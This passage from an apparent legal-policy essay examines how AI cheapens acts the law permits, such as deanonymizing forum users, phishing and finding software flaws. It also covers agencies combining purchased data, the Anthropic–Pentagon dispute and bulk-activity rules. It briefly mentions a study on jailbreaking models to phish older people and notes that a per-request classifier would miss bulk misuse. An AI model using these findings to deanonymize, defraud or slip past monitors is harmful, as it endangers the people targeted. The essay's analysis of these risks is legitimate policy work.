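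Appeal courts will have to resolve the disagreement. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind Lewis, heard arguments about plate readers on 29 July but had not ruled by mid-September. The Norfolk appeal is before the Fourth Circuit, which must also decide whether Chatrie's warrant was valid. In Oklahoma, the authorities had not said by 7 October whether they would appeal Hill's ruling, though Flock told reporters it expected an appeal to succeed.

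## How far has AI cut the cost of acts the law leaves alone?

In *Jones*, Justice Alito relied on the claim that GPS had made it cheap to follow a car for four weeks, but he gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, worked them out. (The title comes from Alito's joke that before modern technology, the police would have needed a very small constable to hide in the suspect's coach for a month.)

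An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year and worked about 2,600 hours, which comes to $50 an hour. A suspect will eventually notice or lose a single agent, so following someone secretly takes a team of about five. With a radio beeper, two agents in one car are enough. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, and a company charges $40 a month for the data. Police can also pay a phone company for a phone's location, at prices that varied widely between companies.

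| Method | One day | 28 days | Per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $6,000 | $168,000 | $250 |
| Five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Beeper and one car | $2,720 | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company (T-Mobile) | $100 | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone company (Sprint) | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They called this a rough rule of thumb and didn't want cost to be the only factor. The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions. Tracking someone with five cars cost only 2.6 times as much as using the beeper that the Court allowed in *Knotts*, while the beeper cost nearly 300 times as much as GPS tracking over four weeks. But they derived the rule from those cases and admit that ten is "somewhat arbitrary".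 Any multiple between about three and 300 would have fitted those figures.

The rule also depends on how long the tracking lasts, because nearly all the cost of GPS comes at the start and end. On Bankston and Soltani's figures, a beeper becomes ten times as expensive as GPS only after about 21 hours, and surveillance by five cars does so after about nine. They wanted a rule that courts could apply easily, but for GPS it brings back a time limit, which depends on the older method the court picks for comparison. Because they would compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, three new generations could each cut the cost fivefold without breaking the rule, although together they would make tracking 125 times cheaper.

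Some intrusive methods pass a test based on cost. A "Stingray" imitates a phone mast to locate nearby phones, including bystanders'. Agents have to drive it around, so it costs $105 an hour to use, about the same as a beeper.

Bankston and Soltani also left out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. Equipment is a large part of the cost of license plate cameras. AI now does the work of reviewing data, so their method would miss most of what AI changes. Even a perfect measure of cost would support only one premise of the argument from a lapsed assumption, namely that the old cost has gone.

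### Naming the person behind a pseudonym

Researchers have since measured how well AI can identify anonymous authors, write deceptive emails and find flaws in software. Fraud and breaking into computers are crimes at any scale, but the law mostly permits the preparatory work. Anyone may read a stranger's public posts, write a persuasive email or look for mistakes in published code.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from what they had written online. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a description of each person and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent), named the wrong person for 25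 and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't time anyone. Even if it took only one hour, at $50, the agent would cost at most a twelfth as much.

The success rate probably overstates how often the agent would identify people who are trying to stay anonymous. Everyone in the test had publicly linked their accounts, and the researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most. They also tested the agent on 33 scientists whose partly redacted interviews the AI company Anthropic had published. As far as the researchers could judge, it identified nine correctly and got two wrong.

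Investigators could already match one person to an online account, and AI has made that easier. Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise. But they also ran the search for 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older algorithm, adapted from one for matching film ratings, found 0.1 percent. A person who spent one minute on each account would need about 37 working weeks to check them all once. Nobody would have done that for 987 people, so searching on this scale is, for practical purposes, a new act.

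People who write little under a pseudonym still have some protection, so the researchers' conclusion that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous posters is a little too strong. In a test on film discussions, with 90 percent of its answers right, their system matched 48.1 percent of users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both sets of posts, but only 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one.

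### Deceptive emails

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. They work better when the sender knows something about the recipient, which used to take research. In an earlier trial by Heiding and colleagues, cited by Lermen and colleagues, AI agents collected public information about people and wrote an email to each of them. Recipients clicked about as often as they did on emails written by human experts. The comparison with experts is a proper human baseline, and it suggests that AI made personalized phishing cheaper but not more effective.

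Later trials are less useful for comparing AI with people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 108 older volunteers in California each received one to three AI-written emails, and some of them clicked. Because AI wrote every email, the trial shows that such emails can deceive people but not whether a human fraudster would have done worse. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) does make the comparison. It showed one group of participants three AI-written emails and another group three that real criminals had sent, along with two harmless emails for each group. The researchers asked participants how suspicious and convincing the emails seemed, because sending them to their intended targets would have raised serious ethical problems. Clicks and ratings are imperfect measures of harm, though, because a fraudster earns nothing until someone pays.

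*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), likewise describes AI as increasing the reach of traditional attacks. In one example from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords. The method was old, but the attacker might not have been able to use it without AI. AI companies call this kind of help "uplift", and it can matter even if AI saves experts no time or money.

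### Flaws in software

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) provides the best comparison with people. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to try to break into their systems, earn about $125,000 a year in the United States, or $60 an hour for a 40-hour week. The researchers concluded that AI systems like theirs, called ARTEMIS, could already compete with testers on flaws found per dollar. But 80% of the testers found a serious flaw on one Windows machine that ARTEMIS missed after reporting some lesser ones. The testers all missed a flaw that ARTEMIS found on an old server, because modern browsers could not open its page.

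Newer figures are lower but have weaker baselines. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), AI agents attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice network for $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding. The most expensive run cost $112. The researchers assumed that a junior tester charging $150 an hour would need eight to sixteen hours, which would cost 10 to 21 times as much, and they called the comparison illustrative. At seven hours, the ratio would have been 9.3, and the agents would have passed Bankston and Soltani's test.

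In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), the security company Snyk compared AI tools with each other and with its own conventional scanner. Where the AI tools' costs were known, they ranged from $0.47 to $21.92 per real flaw found. The conventional scanner took five seconds per real flaw, while most of the AI tools took between 107 and 942. The researchers ran each tool only once per application, and Snyk has an interest in the result, but the comparison is a reminder that people had automated some of this work before language models could do it.

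In all three studies, AI did work that people already did. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues on economic grounds that AI also changes which systems are worth attacking. Developing an attack costs roughly the same whether a program has a hundred users or a million, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop and earns $1 per user. The attack is profitable only if the program has more than 20,000 users. If the cost falls to $200, programs with a few hundred users become worth attacking too, and there are far more of those.

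### The price of a test score

All these costs are likely to keep falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the prices of electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing had never fallen as fast.

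The 13-fold figure is an average. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score is falling 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling only 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. These figures track the price of a fixed score, which differs from what people spend if they always use the newest model. On the practice network, the newest of three models cost $3.63 per finding and the oldest $2.68, though the newest found more.

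If the price falls 13-fold a year, it falls tenfold in just under eleven months. If a court applied the tenfold rule to AI with last year's price as the baseline, a program whose behavior hadn't changed since then would fail. The court would need to compare the program with whatever people did before AI, and Epoch's figures can't be used for this because they only compare AI systems with each other.

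Benchmark scores also don't measure finished work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which researchers gave six models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's best, real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone would still have to check or redo at least some of the work, and wages for doing that haven't fallen 13-fold.

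### The steps that stay expensive

Suppose an act costs $100, of which $60 pays for a step that AI can do. Even if that step becomes free, the act still costs $40, so it is only 2.5 times cheaper. One 13-fold fall in the step's cost achieves most of that saving, bringing the step to $4.62 and the whole act to $44.62. Further falls can save at most another $4.62.

If a share *a* of an act's cost disappears, its cost falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part.

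A real example is the beeper, which let two agents do the work of five. This saved 60 percent of the wages and made following a car about 2.6 times cheaper. GPS then cut more than 99 percent of the remaining cost. This suggests a better reason for the tenfold rule than the one Bankston and Soltani gave. An act can become ten times cheaper only if at least 90 percent of its cost disappears. When most of that cost was wages, this means that hardly anyone still has to take part. Police who use GPS no longer have to convince agents that a suspect is worth a month of sitting in a car.

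When AI does a task, someone often still has to check the results. In Snyk's comparison, the cheapest AI tool cost 47 cents per real flaw, but tools from its product family reported at least 4.8 possible flaws for each real one. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each report (an invented figure), checking costs at least $72 per real flaw. Making the tool free would reduce the total by less than one percent. A rival tool cost 54 cents per real flaw, but tools from its family made at most 1.34 reports for each real flaw, so checking would cost at most about $20.

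In the Hacker News test, the agent named 251 people, 25 of them wrongly. Spending an hour checking each name, at $50 an hour, would cost an investigator $12,550, while the agent cost at most $1,352. Someone who only wanted to harass the users could skip the checking, even though 25 strangers would be harassed by mistake. AI therefore cuts costs by a larger share for people who don't check the names than for those who do.

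Harm can also rise by less than the cost falls for other reasons. A fraudster who can write a million convincing emails still needs bank accounts to receive the money, and people may become more suspicious as they see more fraud. But harm can rise by more than the cost falls if cheaper attacks make many small targets worthwhile. The steps that are still expensive may also become cheaper. GAO reports that attackers have begun to use AI agents for several stages of an attack with little human help. If AI cut another $30 from the $40 that remained in the first example, the act would cost $10, a tenth of the original price.

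A bottleneck on the defenders' side can also make things worse. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Finding flaws helps defenders if they can repair them, but an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, and *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports experts' warnings that AI is finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

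Evidence on actual harm is mixed. According to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 48 incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October, a 2.2-fold rise in five months. At Epoch's average rate, the price of a given AI test score would have fallen about 2.9-fold over the same period, so incidents rose nearly as fast as the price fell. But Marsh's figures cover only two fortnights and one broker's clients, and Marsh also blames companies for taking longer to contain attacks. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected. Both results can be right, since Marsh counted attacks on businesses and its second fortnight came after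 the last poll.

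## Should the state be barred from using AI to combine data it may lawfully hold?

American agencies buy records of people's movements, web browsing and purchases from private companies, generally without a warrant. Until recently, they could buy far more than their staff could read. Language models can now do much of the reading, so some people want the law to restrict what agencies do with records they obtained lawfully. Disagreement over this helped end talks between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026.

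### How purchases become profiles

A profile built from purchased location data typically takes four steps:

1. A free game or weather app shows an advert. In the process it passes the phone's location to advertising firms, along with an advertising ID, a number that stands in for the owner's name.
2. Data brokers buy such records from many apps, merge them and sell them on.
3. An agency buys a copy or a subscription. Gizmodo, citing the news site 404 Media, describes the Department of Homeland Security buying location data that came from adverts on phones.
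4. Software links the records that belong to one person, and an analyst or a language model works out what they reveal.

The advertising ID hides the phone's owner less well than it seems to. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a phone is in a block where 100 people live every night, and in an office where one in 1,000 of the city's residents works every weekday. Neither fact alone identifies the owner, but the two together probably do, because the expected number of the owner's 99 neighbours who work in the same office is only about 0.1.

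Ordinary database software can do that, because both facts are coordinates. Language models help most with records that have no common format. A model can read the titles of web pages, a list of purchases and some restaurant reviews, and write that the owner is probably pregnant and looking for a new job. Advertisers have profiled millions of people with conventional software for years, so David Bader, a computing professor quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), overstates a little when he says that profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical". But the advertisers' software mostly sorted people into categories chosen in advance, while an official can ask a language model almost anything about a person.

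The purchases have legitimate uses. The Spokesman-Review notes that they can produce valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, although critics say they also include data about Americans, sometimes inadvertently.

### What American law permits

Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, phone and internet companies generally can't give customer records to the government without a court order or similar demand. But the statute lets them give many of those records to other businesses, and it doesn't cover most brokers. So an agency can often buy from a broker the same records it would need an order to get from the company that first collected them. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) points to a lack of federal limits on what the government can do with commercially available data.

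The Constitution may limit this use of AI, but the question is unsettled. In *Chatrie*, the police had compelled Google to hand over location records, and the Supreme Court didn't decide whether buying similar records would also be a search. Those who think it would be can argue that the records reveal just as much about a person when the police buy them. The government can answer that brokers sell willingly and that police may generally look at whatever is open to the public. That answer is weaker if brokers sell only to businesses and agencies, because the records then aren't open to the public. Even a ruling against buying location data wouldn't settle whether agencies may buy browsing and shopping records, or what they may do with data they already hold.

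Congress has come close to closing the purchase route. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it, so the bill lapsed. In 2025 Montana restricted such purchases by its own authorities. *Tell Congress*, a campaign page from the watchdog group POGO, asks Congress to do the same nationally. The gap was still open in July 2026, when Patel warned in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) that commercial language models gave the Pentagon a surveillance tool it could turn on Americans.

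These bills restrict buying data, but Congress has also restricted combining it. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires federal agencies to have a written agreement before they compare their databases by computer to check who is entitled to benefits. Before they stop a payment, they must also verify the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it. The agencies already hold the records lawfully, so the statute regulates only the comparison. However, it exempts foreign counterintelligence and criminal investigators who are gathering evidence about a named person, so it does little about the uses in dispute here.

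### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

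In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

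Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused to support this use of AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full account of anyone's life, for huge numbers of people and with little human effort. If such surveillance was legal, he wrote, it was "only because the law has not yet caught up". His case combines the mosaic argument with the argument from a lapsed assumption. He described what AI makes possible but gave no example of the department doing it.

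The government denied wanting to use AI for domestic surveillance. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance was "not our business". Hegseth objected to who would decide, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the department must have access for every lawful purpose.

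Hegseth's argument deserves to be taken seriously because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who sets bad rules for surveillance, but not the head of a software company. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a supplier that declines to sell isn't commanding anyone, and the department could have bought from a competitor. It also matters what "lawful" covers, because if an agency may legally buy a million Americans' records and have a model summarise them, permission for all lawful uses includes that. Parnell and Amodei could both have been right about the law if Parnell was thinking of wiretaps and Amodei of purchased data.

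Accounts of the last days of the talks suggest that the disagreement was about purchased data. The San Juan Daily Star, citing people briefed on the negotiations, reports that Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has its own court and rules, but wanted a binding promise that the department would not use Claude on the commercial data, which had no such court. Çıtak (2026), in *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks*, says the company refused to delete a clause against the "analysis of bulk acquired data". In an internal memo quoted by techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* (2026), Amodei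 wrote that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's other terms if the company deleted that phrase. The memo gives one side's account, though it fits what the people briefed on the talks described.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

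### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours. It published the main clause, which allows use "for all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law and safety protocols. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original limits on surveillance covered only "private information", which left out data bought from brokers.

After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Department of War added stricter terms on 2 March. The terms, printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), prohibit the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. They also record the department's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

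The department accepted a limit on commercial data from OpenAI three days after it broke with Anthropic over one. The difference seems to be that Anthropic's clause, as reported, covered a kind of data whatever the purpose, while OpenAI's depends on what the user means to do. Tech Policy Press warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could undercut the protection. Suppose an agency looking for spies buys the records of every phone that has been near a foreign embassy and has a model profile all 10,000 owners. If most are Americans who live nearby, the agency can say it wasn't deliberately tracking them, which would not have mattered under Anthropic's clause.

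The practical advantage of OpenAI's terms is that its models run on servers where the company operates its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests). OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the department respects the limits. That is more than Anthropic could do. But a request to summarise one person's file looks the same whether it is the only one or the first of a million, so a classifier that judges each request separately would miss the difference. To detect it, OpenAI would also have to count the requests.

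### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had no plausible basis for fearing sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

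The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader statute from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions. The statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good motives don't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't alter a model once the department has it, but the majority reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department will need new versions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

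On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

Neither court had to decide whether the state may use AI to combine purchased records. The California judge accepted that the department may choose its AI supplier, so even if Anthropic won completely, the department could still buy a model without the restriction. Contracts are therefore a weak way to protect the public. They bind one supplier at a time, the parties can rewrite them privately, and the people in the records can't enforce them. Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* points out that the dispute also concerned only the surveillance of Americans, and that neither company's terms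 protected anyone else.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, prohibits unauthorised surveillance with AI. Small Wars Journal calls this one of the clearest civil liberties commitments in any American AI policy document, but notes that it has no dedicated oversight. The memorandum also does not address the main problem, because an agency that buys and combines records it may lawfully buy is arguably not conducting unauthorised surveillance.

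### Europe's two adjectives

The European Union's AI Act restricts some mass identification directly, through bans that have applied since February 2025. Two of them concern faces.

One provision of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through the "untargeted scraping" (automatic copying) of facial images from the internet or security cameras. The ban has no exception for the police. Anyone may look at a stranger's holiday photographs online, and a person could save a few hundred by hand. The ban depends on whether the collector is looking for anyone in particular, not on the number of pictures. The European Commission's guidelines compare untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can. A program that collects 10,000 pictures of one fugitive is targeted, but one that collects a single picture of each of 10,000 passers-by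 for a recognition database is not.

The word "untargeted" therefore limits scale without setting a number. Hardly anybody collects faces indiscriminately in small quantities, because a database of 50 random strangers is useless. A rule against the indiscriminate method catches nearly all massive collection and avoids the grouping problem. But the Commission also treats a search for a predefined group as targeted, so an agency could define its group as everyone who attended a protest in a given year, collect a great many faces, and still call the search targeted.

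The other ban covers the police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. Such a system compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch list, without their taking part. (Unlocking a phone or going through a passport gate doesn't count, because the person is confirming a claimed identity.) The police may use it only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

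- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A national law must also permit the use, and the police need prior approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the results.

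The term "real-time" also turns a difference in speed into a category. Fast identification lets the police stop someone before he leaves the square, which helps them catch an attacker but also frightens demonstrators. The definition includes short delays so that the police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute. The Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person is likely to have left.

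The category fits less well when the police record a demonstration and identify everyone the next morning, because they learn the same names as they would have live. The Act classifies systems for this later identification as high-risk rather than banning them outright. It generally requires approval for a search for a suspect, and it forbids the police to use the systems in an untargeted way with no link to a crime. Most of the protection from the next morning's search therefore again depends on the word "untargeted".

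Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight could not have taken this shape in Europe. If so, the AI Act is not the reason, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and neither ban covers location, browsing or shopping records.

A 2023 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is closer to the American dispute. It concerned statutes from Hesse and Hamburg that let the police run automated analysis across their own databases. The police held the data lawfully, but the court decided that the analysis was a separate interference with people's rights because it can produce new knowledge about them. The court didn't ban the analysis, but it required the police to have stronger reasons as they combine more data or use more complex methods, up to an identifiable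 danger to something as important as life or liberty. A legislature can allow analysis for weaker reasons if it limits the data and the methods.

### One suspect, or everyone in a city

The best argument against a ban is that analysis adds no new records. If an officer may read each of a hundred records, it seems odd to forbid her to read them together, or to have a machine help. Combining them may also spare people a greater intrusion, such as police questioning. Suppose a child disappears from a park while 200 phones are nearby. By combining location and vehicle records, the police might rule out 197 owners and question three. Without the analysis, they would have to question all 200 or pick some on a hunch.

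Richard Posner, the judge who upheld GPS tracking in 2007, argued in 2005 that having computers sift data protects privacy because no human reads most of it. That argument was good for a filter that discarded whatever didn't match, but it is weaker for a language model, which can write a profile of each of the 197 people and store it where any officer can find it later.

Supporters of a bar argue that the harm comes from the analysis. The home address and the office in the earlier example were harmless until somebody put them together. The Fourth Circuit's ruling on Baltimore's planes supports this view. It treated access to the stored images as a search because of what police could infer from them. If the law applies only to collection, an agency that bought data to look for smugglers can use it years later to look for journalists' sources.

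An analyst might need eight hours to read a year of one suspect's records and write a profile, which costs $400 at $50 an hour, while a model might do it for $2. (These figures are also invented.) A ban on AI would barely protect the suspect, because police who suspect him of a serious crime will pay the $400. He may even be better off with the model if it finds the receipt that proves he was elsewhere. A rule about when the police may assemble the file at all would protect him, whether a person or a model reads it.

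In a city of 500,000 adults, reading everyone's file would take analysts four million hours, or 2,000 people working for a year, at a cost of $200 million. Using the model would cost $1 million. A ban on AI would make a large difference here, because no police force would hire 2,000 people to profile a city in which nearly everyone is innocent.

The analysis is also much less reliable when the police run it on everyone. Suppose five people in the city are planning an attack, and the model flags all five but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people. It will flag about 500 innocent people along with the five, so 99 percent of its suspects will be innocent. Now suppose the police use the same model, with the same accuracy, only on people they already have grounds to suspect, one in ten of whom is planning an attack. Out of 1,000 such people, it will flag the 100 who are planning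 an attack and about one who isn't.

The case against combining records is strong for a whole city but weak for one suspect, so a general bar on AI would be the wrong rule. A better rule would require officials to have a reason connected to a particular person before they combine different kinds of records about him, with or without AI, and would forbid profiling everyone to see who looks suspicious. Like the European ban on scraping, this rule depends on whether the search is targeted, so it needs no numerical threshold.

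The missing child is the hard case because the police have a place and a time but no suspect. A strict rule about named people would stop them from ruling out the 197. An exception would have to cover a specific serious crime, as the European ones do, and require the police to get a judge's approval and delete the profiles of people they rule out. Without the deletion requirement, a city could acquire everyone's profile over the years through searches that were each justified.

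## How does the law already limit acts done in bulk by machines?

European lawmakers banned the untargeted scraping of faces without setting a numerical threshold. Other rules on bulk activity depend on a number, on what a machine can do, or on how a judge weighs the harm. Most of these rules are older than today's AI, so there has been time to see where each type fails.

### Counting messages, trades and papers

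| Activity | Number | Counted for | What happens past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive commercial email (US) | More than 100 in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year | Each sender | A crime that can bring prison |
| Automated trading (EU) | On average 2 messages a second in one security, or 4 in all securities on a trading venue | Each firm at each venue | Licensing and record-keeping duties |
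| Papers sent to arXiv | 2 in a calendar month | Each submitter | The next paper waits |

Congress set numerical limits on bulk email in 2003. A U.S. Senate report on the bill listed spam's harms to individuals, including the time spent deleting it and looking for real messages that a filter had deleted by mistake. These harms are small but add up, so a count was a natural choice. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* defines "multiple" messages as more than 2,500 in a day, 25,000 in 30 days or 250,000 in a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, a sender who exceeds any of these limits can get three years in prison.

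Using three periods at once makes it hard to get round the limit by sending slowly. Someone who sends exactly 100 messages a day never breaks the daily limit, but breaks the 30-day limit on day 11. Someone who sends 33 a day stays within the daily and 30-day limits, but breaks the yearly limit after ten months. Justice Kagan asked in *Chatrie* how often the clock on a time limit would reset, and the spam statute's use of several overlapping periods is a fairly good answer.

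Volume alone is never enough for a conviction. The offences in the U.S. Code include breaking into a computer to send messages through it, and relaying messages through a computer to mislead people. A company that sends ten million honestly labelled adverts commits none of these crimes. Congress used volume to separate petty deception from deception that deserves prison, so the statute doesn't restrict a permitted act because of its scale.

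Spam kept growing for years after the law took effect in 2004, and by the end of the decade it made up most of the world's email. Filters probably did more than the criminal law to keep it out of the average inbox. But the growth is weak evidence against the law's numerical limit, because many spammers worked from abroad and sent their messages through other people's infected computers, where prosecutors could not easily count them.

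The European trading rule comes from a 2017 regulation. According to the National Law Review, its first test is an average of at least two messages a second in a single financial instrument, such as one company's shares. A message is an order, a quote or a cancellation. At two a second, a trading day of eight and a half hours would produce 61,200 messages, far more than a person could type. Britain kept the two-a-second figure after leaving the EU, in *High frequency algorithmic trading technique*.

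A firm above that rate counts as a high-frequency trader if it also uses very fast connections and lets a program place orders without human intervention. It then needs a licence even if it trades only with its own money, and it must keep time-ordered records of all its orders and cancellations for regulators. The rule doesn't limit how fast the firm may trade, so the amount of fast trading since the rule took effect is a poor measure of whether it works. A better measure would be whether regulators used the records to catch more market manipulation.

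Because the test uses an average, it measures volume more than speed. A firm that sent 1,000 messages a second for one minute and none for the rest of the day would average just under two a second. The second test counts messages for all securities on a venue, which stops firms from avoiding the limit by spreading messages over many shares. But both tests apply to each venue separately. A firm could send three messages a second on each of five venues, divided between two shares, and stay below both limits while sending 15 a second in total.

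### When speed is the whole problem

In *Speed* (2021), Chesterman argues that fast computers threaten existing regulation merely by letting people do lawful things more quickly, such as trading shares or adjusting prices. He suggested in *Move Fast and Break Things* (2020) that many changes in the digital economy result more from fast data processing than from anything like intelligence. If so, some difficulties that people attribute to AI arose with much simpler programs.

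Prices are the better example, because speed can do harm without any increase in volume. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a petrol station cuts its price and attracts 20 extra customers an hour. If its rival takes ten hours to match the cut, the station gains 200 customers. If the rival's software matches it within a minute, the station gains fewer than one, so it has little reason to cut prices. Drivers pay more, even though the two owners never agreed on prices and shopkeepers have always responded to their rivals' prices.

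Exchanges deal with sudden crashes through circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. Because falling prices trigger the halt, nobody needs to decide which firms' orders to count together. But Chesterman doubts that such pauses can solve all the problems of speed. Prices at the petrol stations, for example, never crash, so they would never trigger a circuit breaker. A regulator would have to slow ordinary price changes instead, perhaps by allowing each station one a day.

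### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before other scientists have reviewed them. Since 1 October 2026 it has let each person submit two papers a calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Of the three numbers in the table, only this one restricts an act that is acceptable in itself. A careful scientist with three excellent papers must hold one back.

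*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains arXiv's reasons. Before AI there was "an easily discernible, practical limit" to how fast people could produce papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few submitters who went well beyond it. This is the argument from a lapsed assumption, made by the organisation that had relied on the assumption, and it is better evidence of why something was permitted than legislatures usually leave.

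arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, Thomas Dietterich, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and using up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

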